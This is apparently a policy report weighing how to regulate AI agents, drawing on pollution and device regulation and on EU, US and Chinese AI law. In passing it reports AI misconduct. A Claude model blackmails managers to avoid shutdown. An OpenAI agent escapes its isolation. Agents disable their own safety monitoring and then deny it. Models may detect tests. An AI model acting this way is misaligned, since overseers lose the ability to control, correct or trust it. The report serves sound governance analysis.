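| A named employee must approve every large payment | None, because the firm would have to keep the approvals and pay $50,000 in total |
| An error limit that the firm already meets | $10,000 in lower costs |
| A plan against unauthorised payments, or reasonable care | $10,000 if the regulator accepts the checker, but a loss of $20,000 if it insists on approvals as well |
| Compensation for every loss | $25,000, from lower costs and lower payouts |

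The first row is the main argument that prescriptive rules stop safety techniques from improving. A firm gains nothing from a better method that the rule doesn't recognise, so whoever invents one has no customers. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers refused, but it would not satisfy a rule that requires approval by a named employee. A firm may even hide an improvement if it expects the regulator to respond by raising the standard, which economists call the ratchet effect.

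A definite requirement also has an advantage for inventors, because it creates a market. If ten thousand firms must have employees approve payments, a software company can sell them all a better approval screen, and it knows what the product has to do. Under a vague duty, neither the inventor nor the customers know whether the regulator will accept a new method. If *p* is the chance that it accepts the checker, the wholesaler can expect to gain from switching only when:

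> p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $20,000 > 0, so p > 2/3

A vague duty can keep a good safeguard off the market even though the law doesn't forbid it, because a cautious firm would want better odds of being found compliant before releasing it.

### Sulphur scrubbers

A 1977 American law required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from their exhaust. The scrubbers had to remove 90% of the gas, or 70% at plants with very low emissions. The law was partly meant to protect the jobs of miners in areas with high-sulphur coal, since plants might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal. In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted, but they could reduce emissions by any method and sell unused permits.

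Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used records of 180 scrubbers to compare the two systems:

| | Scrubbers under the 1977 requirement | Scrubbers from 1990 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 41 | 26 |
| Removed exactly 90% | 44% | 12% |
| Removed 95% or more | 17% | 73% |

Popp also tested whether new patents led to better scrubbers by adding up past patents on sulphur control, each weighted for the time an invention takes to spread and then become obsolete. Patents before 1990 had no detectable effect on how much gas a scrubber removed, but the average patent cut a scrubber's yearly running cost by about $4,100, out of roughly $3 million. Patents from the 1990s cut costs by about $6,400 each, and a typical year's patents also raised the share of gas removed by about 1.6 percentage points.

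Inventors filed more patents on sulphur control under the mandate, before 1990, than they did afterwards. They concentrated on cheaper ways to reach 90%, because that was what plants would pay for. Popp estimates that each invention saved the industry about $6 million over the life of the equipment, while American firms spent about $1.5 million on research per patent. Popp also checked whether better designs from the 1970s had gone unused until permits made them worth installing, and found no sign of this.

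However, the comparison does not fully separate prescriptive rules from outcome standards. The 1977 law required both scrubbers and a fixed removal rate, and the fixed rate may have done as much to hold back better scrubbers, because a plant gained nothing by removing 95% instead of 90%. An ordinary outcome standard has the same weakness, as the *Salmonella* limit for chicken showed. Under the permit system, every extra ton a plant removed saved it money.

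The plants that installed scrubbers in the 1990s may also have been unusual. Many others switched fuel instead, which produced about 55% of the reduction in 1995, so scrubbers may have gone mainly to the plants that gained most from highly effective scrubbing. Popp controls for the price of low-sulphur coal and the sulphur content of each plant's fuel, but other differences could remain. The switching also shows that the mandate had kept plants from using cleaner coal as an alternative to scrubbers, though it was often cheaper than building a better scrubber.

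Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, also studied SO2 scrubbers. A companion paper, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, combined patents with interviews, conference proceedings, research budgets and records of how scrubbers improved with experience. It found that both regulation and the expectation of regulation stimulated invention. Policies that created demand for scrubbers seem to have prompted more invention than those that supported research directly.

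This fits the large number of patents Popp found under the mandate. A firm requirement can prompt inventors to start work, and its wording affects whether they look for a cheaper safeguard, a more effective one or a different method. Expectations also matter when a regulator is slow, as OSHA is, because inventors can begin work as soon as they believe a requirement is coming.

### Research budgets in seven countries

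*Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009) looks beyond scrubbers, using a 2003 postal survey of about 4,200 manufacturing sites in seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan. Managers rated how strict their environmental rules were and how important different kinds of rule were to their production. They also reported whether the site had a budget for environmental research, and about 9% said it did.

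Sites where performance standards mattered were more likely to have such a budget. The estimates imply that a 9% chance would rise to about 13%. Very strict regulation had an effect of similar size. Technology standards, which specify the equipment, and pollution taxes had no detectable effect. Lanoie and colleagues suggest that the taxes may have been too rare or too low to matter.

The survey gives outcome standards only modest support. Research budgets are an indirect measure of innovation, and a site that already does research may pay more attention to performance standards. Among managers who rated the standards "very important", the estimate for performance standards also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between it and the estimate for technology standards could easily be due to chance.

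Other researchers got different results from the same survey. One team found no effect from any particular kind of rule, while another found that technology standards reduced investment in environmental research. The evidence that strictness matters is more consistent, since even the first team found that it had an effect. A government that chooses flexible rules but asks very little of firms may therefore get few new safeguards.

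### The cost of going first

Even a strict requirement can discourage an inventor who doesn't know what evidence the regulator wants. Stern studied this problem in medical devices in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014). According to the 2017 version, the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34% longer than later firms, an extra 7.2 months. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

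The novelty of the technology accounted for little of the delay in approval. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how a device works and uncertainty about what an application should contain. A regulator can greatly reduce the second kind by publishing instructions. When the FDA did so for nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

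Nine is a small number. The FDA chose when to publish and may have waited until it understood a device better, and that understanding could have shortened reviews anyway. The study also measures delays to products, many of which were not safeguards.

Outcome-based principles can give each firm a reason to wait for another to propose a new safeguard first. The first wholesaler to propose an automatic payment checker, for example, would have to show the regulator how to judge one, and its competitors could then get theirs accepted faster. A prescriptive rule avoids this problem for the methods it names, but it gives firms even less reason to develop others.

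### Safety techniques that change within months

The scrubbers in Popp's study came into service over 24 years. Methods for making AI models safer can change much faster, partly because AI systems now help develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

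For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and started again. Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed:

> gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the results on all of them.

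The agents proposed about 1,600 methods. Anthropic reports that the best ones closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, and also worked on a test the agents had not seen. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for seven of the ten faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, or 8.6 hours on the four faults where a human idea had some success.

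The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts at each fault. The main experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. All ten faults had established tests, so the agents could tell when they were making progress.

The report's earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a stronger claim than the later one, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when people cannot easily judge the results, automated research could produce badly misleading safety cases even if the agents do not try to deceive anyone.

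### A training rule from 2024

Preference training is a safeguard in which a person or another model compares pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Tülu 3, a published method for training language models, used about 300,000 such pairs in 2024. A regulator looking at this practice that year might have required every developer to use at least 100,000 pairs.

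In 2026, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Preference training is still in use, and in the experiments on small models it accounted for 95% of the methods the agents proposed against power seeking. But the number of examples is now a poor measure of how well a developer has trained its model. Under the hypothetical rule, a developer with 100,000 carelessly chosen examples would comply, while one with 2,400 well-chosen examples would be in breach.

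The regulator could not simply replace 100,000 with 2,400. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training, the tests covered only ten faults, and the fully trained model still scored better. A new number could also be out of date within a year. An outdated rule makes it less worthwhile to develop a better safeguard, an effect that the break-even calculation for prescriptive rules left out.

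### Leaving room for better safeguards

A regulator can keep much of the certainty of a fixed rule while letting firms use any other method that protects people equally well, as OSHA does for grain dust. The wholesaler could then replace its approvals with the automatic checker and save $10,000 a year, but it needs an affordable way to show that the checker works as well. The regulator could, for example, run 200 forged invoices through both and accept the checker if it catches at least as many as the approvals do. Few firms will try to prove a new method if the proof costs far more than they expect to save.

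The regulator should also publish the methods it accepts, with the evidence and its reasons. The next wholesaler would then know that its own chance of acceptance was well above two-thirds. Publication lets competitors benefit from evidence that the first firm paid for, so the regulator could waive first applicants' fees or review their applications sooner. It should also state that it will still consider other methods, so that firms don't simply copy the accepted one.

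Allowing equivalent safeguards does not by itself give firms a reason to do better than the existing one. Popp's results suggest that firms also need to benefit from exceeding the minimum. A regulator could inspect the best performers less often, or make firms compensate customers for any losses that still occur. Either approach would have to rely on results that firms cannot easily distort, unlike the German banks' estimates of their own risks.

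Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on only one test, their methods did not carry over to other tests. In the main experiments, the agents knew the names of their tests but never saw the questions, and they did not know that a further test existed. A regulator could similarly tell inventors which abilities it will measure, keep the questions secret and hold back one test for the final decision.

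## What current laws and proposals require for AI agents

A regulator can keep test questions secret only if the law lets it run the tests. The SAFE AI Act, a draft in the US Congress, would let a federal agency test the most advanced AI models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that mostly leave testing to the developer but specify what it must publish and report and what it may not do.

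Few of these laws mention agents. The EU drafted its AI Act before agents were in wide use, and the two American state laws refer to "frontier models". Singapore, China and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have addressed agents by name, but mainly in guidance.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Most of them fall on the "provider", the firm that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

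| Provision | What it requires | Style | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No use of AI for listed purposes, such as social scoring or reading workers' emotions | Prescriptive rule (a ban) | February 2025 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Document general-purpose models; for the most capable, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Mostly management-based | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
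| Article 9 | Run a continuous risk management process for a high-risk system | Management-based | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively | Principle | As Article 9 |
| Article 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Principle | As Article 9 |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months | Prescriptive rule | As Article 9 |

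The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but the technical standards that firms would use to comply were late. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act carry the law's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some of the bans are precise. For example, an employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on manipulation is much less precise, because a regulator has to show that the system distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, "significant harm". It covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it, so a firm could break the law if its sales agent learned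 by itself to pressure confused customers.

Article 9 resembles the hazard plan for apple juice. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, choose measures against them and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no limit and doesn't supply the thresholds, so the provider chooses the numbers it has to meet, as the German banks did when they estimated their own risks.

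Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The provider and deployer decide how many people to use and which steps they should watch. The article is more exact about remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Gardhouse and colleagues think the article suits agents badly, because firms buy agents so that people don't have to follow each step. If an agent can send forty payments before anyone looks at the screen, being able to stop it does little good.

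They find a different problem in Article 15, which requires the provider to declare how accurate its system is. That makes sense for software that reads invoices. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to measure it against.

An agent can achieve its goal by means that nobody wanted. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company with the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The blackmail would not have lowered a score that measured only how well Claude promoted competitiveness.

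### Which agents are high-risk

Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. Outside regulated products, a system is high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Buying stock for a warehouse is not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the wholesaler's agent even after they take effect, although the agent could empty an account that holds customers' deposits.

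General-purpose agents are harder to classify because one product can both restock a warehouse and sort job applications. Under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, such a product counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that people could foreseeably use the agent to sort applications.

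If the wholesaler buys an agent meant only for purchasing and adapts it to choose staff, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, although it knows little about the model inside. A June 2026 amendment tries to address this by requiring the original provider to share technical documents and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. RobotCorp's engineers lacked this kind of help when they tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. But the original provider is exempt from these requirements if it has "clearly specified" that customers should not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a cautious developer may include that statement to avoid them.

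### The code of practice for the largest models

The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply regardless of how a customer uses them, so they cover the model inside the wholesaler's agent. When deciding whether to include a model below the compute threshold in this category, the Commission can consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other factors. Few other provisions of the Act address the differences between an agent and a chatbot.

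A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that developers who follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding duties, though developers may choose another method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

The code is more useful for agents than the Act it interprets. Every signatory must assess four risks:

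- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The developer must test the model with tools and supporting software, as part of an agent that takes many actions, and consider whether the model might collude with other AI systems. Independent evaluators normally take part. The developer sets its own acceptable risk levels and safety margin, but if the risk is too high, it must hold the model back until better safeguards are in place. This is management-based regulation, much like the wholesaler's duty to plan, with a fixed minimum list of hazards added.

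### California and New York

The American state laws took shape after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators responded to the controversy over that bill by shifting their attention from liability to transparency. Published safety frameworks have since become the centre of what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models.

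California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble the California law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it.

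In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, California enforces both planning and carrying out the plan. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. However, it does not decide whether the framework's commitments are strong enough, so a developer can comply by making and keeping weak ones, as long as the framework covers the required subjects.

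Neither law regulates "agents", but California's definition of catastrophic risk describes them quite closely. It covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, or that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition applies only when the risk is of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Theft from the wholesaler's account would not qualify because the loss would be many thousands of times too small.

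Legislators set reporting deadlines much more exactly than they set safeguards:

| Law or code | Time to report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days for a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, largest models | 15 days for other serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
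| California | 15 days for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours for a safety incident |

These deadlines are easy to check, but someone must first decide whether a reportable incident has occurred. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident require a death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

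In September, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would be reportable under California's definition only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it had, with far more information than the state has.

The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from earlier in 2026, defined critical safety incidents differently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the proposal's definition did not require actual harm, but it left out deception by the model. It would therefore have covered more near misses of some kinds but missed one of the clearest warnings that an agent is escaping control.

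### Three bills in Congress

Critics of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, objected mostly to its plan to override state laws. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, replaced it with the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version set requirements based on a developer's size, including risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. It would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

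Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

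| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the developer needs | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Approval before release | A model that meets government safety standards |
| Support | Democratic sponsor, in talks with Obernolte | Democratic sponsor | Two Democrats and one Republican; still a discussion draft |

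MONITOR is closest to the British offshore regime, because a company would need the regulator's agreement before going ahead. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

FRONTIER relies more on outside verification. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, supported the July version and gave the usual argument against prescriptive rules. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", but that having competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes will work. For that to work, verifiers would have to compete on accuracy.

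The SAFE AI Act combines more regulatory approaches than the other laws and proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release, so the tests would cover agents working inside the developer's own offices. A new regulator would write the safety standards later, so they could be outcome-based or prescriptive.

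The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is the most direct provision on agents in any of the three bills, and it would bring back the liability that state legislators moved away from after SB 1047. If a wholesaler's purchasing agent broke into a supplier's computer to get a lower price, the supplier could seek compensation from the model's developer, even if the wholesaler had set the agent up.

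Another part of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, require companies to "specify" and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. These would be strong powers, but a lot depends on what is measured, as the dispute over perplexity shows, and the draft leaves that difficult choice for later.

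Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would start in July 2028. That is far quicker than OSHA's average, but Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly.

### Voluntary standards for agents

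CAISI already works on agents, though it has no power to compel anyone. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common technical standards. Another part of NIST published a concept paper that month on agents' identity and authorisation. The paper discusses how a computer system could determine which agent is contacting it, whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do.

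These questions are similar to the wholesaler's problem. If a payment carries a verifiable record that the agent may buy packaging only from three named suppliers, the bank's software can reject an invoice from a fourth. A regulator could later turn a standard for such records into a prescriptive rule, as OSHA did with many industry codes. NIST's standards are voluntary for private firms, although a customer can require one in a contract.

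CAISI's position also depends on Congress. The Great American AI Act would have established it in statute and had the Commerce Secretary appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is also voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the country's digital industries, advises firms to:

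- limit an agent's tools and permissions before using it;
- make named people accountable for it;
- test and monitor it;
- tell users what it can do.

The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and warns that reviewers may come to trust an agent too much. Each firm decides which checkpoints are significant. Most of the advice would fit a management duty, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

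### China's opinions on agents

China has gone further in treating agents as a separate subject of policy. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the opinions define an agent as a system capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" and name 19 fields in which China wants to use agents.

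In the translation published with Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, China's policy opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and an agent must not exceed what they have authorised.

This structure is sensible for a purchasing agent, but it doesn't settle which payments belong in which group or what "authorised" covers. If the wholesaler tells its agent to pay all suppliers' invoices and the agent pays a forged one, the two sides could argue about whether the agent exceeded its authority or made a mistake within it.

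The opinions also divide agents by risk. In sensitive fields, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and can require firms to file their agents with the authorities, have them tested and recall faulty ones. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, rules set by platforms and industry self-regulation. They also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

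The Chinese document is mostly a plan for regulation that officials still have to write. Its original text, which Sinocism prints beside its own translation, describes safety, reliability and trustworthiness as 底线要求, or bottom-line requirements. But the safety section sets no measurable limits, reporting deadlines or fines, and repeatedly calls for officials to "explore", "study" or "improve" arrangements.

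The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that China's first national standards for connecting agents cover identity codes, credentials, descriptions of an agent's abilities and the way it calls tools. Their GB/Z prefix marks them as technical guidance rather than compulsory standards. In September China also published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which treats agents' risks separately and covers them from design and planning through memory and tool use to shutdown. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on these developments, reports progress on identity and permissions but describes the means of assigning responsibility after a failure as the least developed part.

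Local governments and companies are supplementing the national opinions. In October, Beijing adopted ten measures on agents. One is to "explore" tiered supervision, so the city had still not settled the tiers five months after the national opinions. It had already registered phone assistants from Xiaomi and Samsung, along with one called Doubao, according to Science and Technology Daily (October 2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-regulation pact on trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, the same newspaper reported.

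### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough

Lawmakers have generally set exact rules for matters that an official can settle without understanding AI: which developers a law covers, how many days they have to report and how long they must keep records. They have left firms to identify the hazards and choose the safeguards. The laws and proposals differ most in who judges those choices and when.

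| Text | Who judges first | Who can overrule that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | The provider, through self-assessment | National authorities, usually after the system is on sale |
| EU AI Act, largest models | The developer | The EU's AI Office, which can demand information, test the model and restrict its sale |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody, if its framework covers the required subjects; the attorney general can sue if the developer breaks it |
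| China's opinions, sensitive fields | Regulators, where they require filing or tests | Regulators can order a recall |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | An independent verifier | The federal regulator, before release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary, who can block release |

In Europe, regulators can still inspect firms that assess themselves, and a lot depends on those later inspections, as it does at American chemical plants. Agents complicate inspection because the AI Office supervises the largest models, while national authorities supervise many of the systems that firms build with them, and a failure may come from the combination of model and system. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay action, and that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise they need.

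In the United States, the White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same incentive to please their clients as the pollution auditors in Gujarat who reported false readings.

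## Does the argument for flexible regulation hold for AI agents?

An auditor can report that a developer has broken its own safety plan, but under most current laws the developer still decides what goes into the plan. The strongest case for leaving that decision to firms comes from Coglianese and Crum and from Schuett and colleagues. Their arguments rest on five premises, which hold up unevenly against the evidence of 2026:

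| Premise | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents and their uses are too varied and fast-changing for fixed rules | In part: yes for judging what an agent does, much less for limiting what it can reach |
| Results are hard to measure | In part: yes for rare and severe harm, no for common errors |
| Firms know most about the risks | Yes, but they miss some problems and keep quiet about others |
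| Firms' interests overlap enough with the public's, or the law can make them overlap | In part: only under more outside pressure than firms face now |
| Regulators can judge a firm's plan | Not yet |

### The argument at its strongest

Coglianese and Crum think AI has too many uses, and gains too many new ones, for a regulator to anticipate them all and set guardrails for each. They prefer management-based regulation, which they liken to a leash because it gives AI room to explore but requires human oversight.

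*Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife and applies the same reasoning to an agent, which it likens to an expert who does many kinds of work. A regulator writing prescriptive rules would have to foresee every use. An outcome standard might suit a restaurant's AI system that only takes orders, but if the owner later lets it answer questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill someone. Liability comes after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove who caused it. That leaves management-based regulation, which the paper calls "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" such variety.

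Coglianese and Crum give the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not determine what she was. The human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone. A rule requiring a supervisor in the car would not have saved her, because the car already had one. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

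They don't expect a leash to work without inspection, and warn that firms may otherwise "go through the motions". They would also accept a fixed rule where a hazard is well understood, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line number when somebody asks how to harm themselves.

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position on frontier developers. They would begin mostly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how firms comply, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. This advice depends on seven assumptions:

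- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and access to information;
- regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

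They add that anyone who disputes these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules. The last assumption limits where the argument applies. A frontier developer can afford lawyers and safety staff to work out what a vague duty means, but a wholesaler with one AI purchasing agent would probably prefer a specific rule.

### How alike agents are

Agents do more varied work than food plants, but the industry behind them is far more concentrated. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, proposes covering only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) expects this to cover a handful of companies, whereas American meat inspectors deal with thousands of plants.

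The small number of developers gives only limited support to the case for prescriptive rules. By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule is worth writing when many firms face the same question, and a rule for five developers saves only five inquiries. With so few, a regulator could send a team to each one. Rules about particular models would also soon be out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers rather than individual models, because a system's abilities now come from a combination of the model, the software around it and the computing power it can use. Deployers are also far more numerous than developers. Thousands of firms build their own agents, some of them on models that anyone can download.

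Common tool interfaces provide a stronger objection. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to tools. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A tool's owner publishes the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. The model outputs a request, such as "pay this supplier this amount", and ordinary software carries it out.

A regulator could require a check between the request and the bank. The check would work the same way whichever model made the request, and whether a forged invoice or a misread budget had prompted it. Similarly, heat killed *E. coli* in all the juice factories, even though their buildings differed. Fixed rules on permissions, spending limits and record-keeping could therefore apply to many agents and outlast several generations of models.

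But a payment can pass such a check and still not be sensible. An agent that gives medical advice or negotiates a lease can do harm through what it writes, and there may be no single request for software to block. Some agents also click through websites as a person would, which gives the software less information to check than a labelled payment request. The variety that Coglianese and Crum describe does matter for these judgements, but it is a weaker reason to avoid fixed limits on an agent's access.

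### What a complete log can measure

The premise that results are hard to measure is wrong for frequent mistakes that a clerk can recognise. A faulty gauge misled the operators at the Texas City refinery, but an agent's actions already pass through software that can record each payment, message and file change in order. The software can also record blocked attempts, so a near miss leaves evidence that it might not leave in a refinery.

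However, a log of the agent's actions may not show the harm they caused. For example, a $2,000 payment to a forger posing as a supplier looks like any other payment until the real supplier asks for its money.

There is also too much for people to read. Suppose a company's agents take two million actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer reads one entry every 30 seconds for seven hours. She will get through 840 entries. If she picks them at random, her chance of seeing even one harmful action is less than 1%. Automatic monitoring can pick out suspicious entries, but then somebody has to find out how many harmful ones it misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers using agents for AI research report how much of the agents' work a person examined, as a share of the total, and whether that person could assess it given its volume and speed.

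The agent may also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A regulator could require firms to keep logs where agents cannot alter them, a safeguard specific enough to suit a fixed rule.

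Logs are least useful for assessing the harms people fear most. Even a year of clean records puts only a loose limit on the rate of a rare disaster, and a model that can detect tests may produce clean test records even if it would cause harm in real use. So although agents are easier to observe than chemical plants, their chance of causing a catastrophe is about as hard to measure.

### What the firms knew in 2026

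Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Outsiders could not have assembled most of this record, because a developer holds the training runs, logs and internal test results. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why the gap between what developers and outsiders know is wider than in older industries. A researcher can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart. But someone who tests an AI model over the internet can't see what filters the developer has added, how often real users ask a given question, or whether the developer has changed the model since the test.

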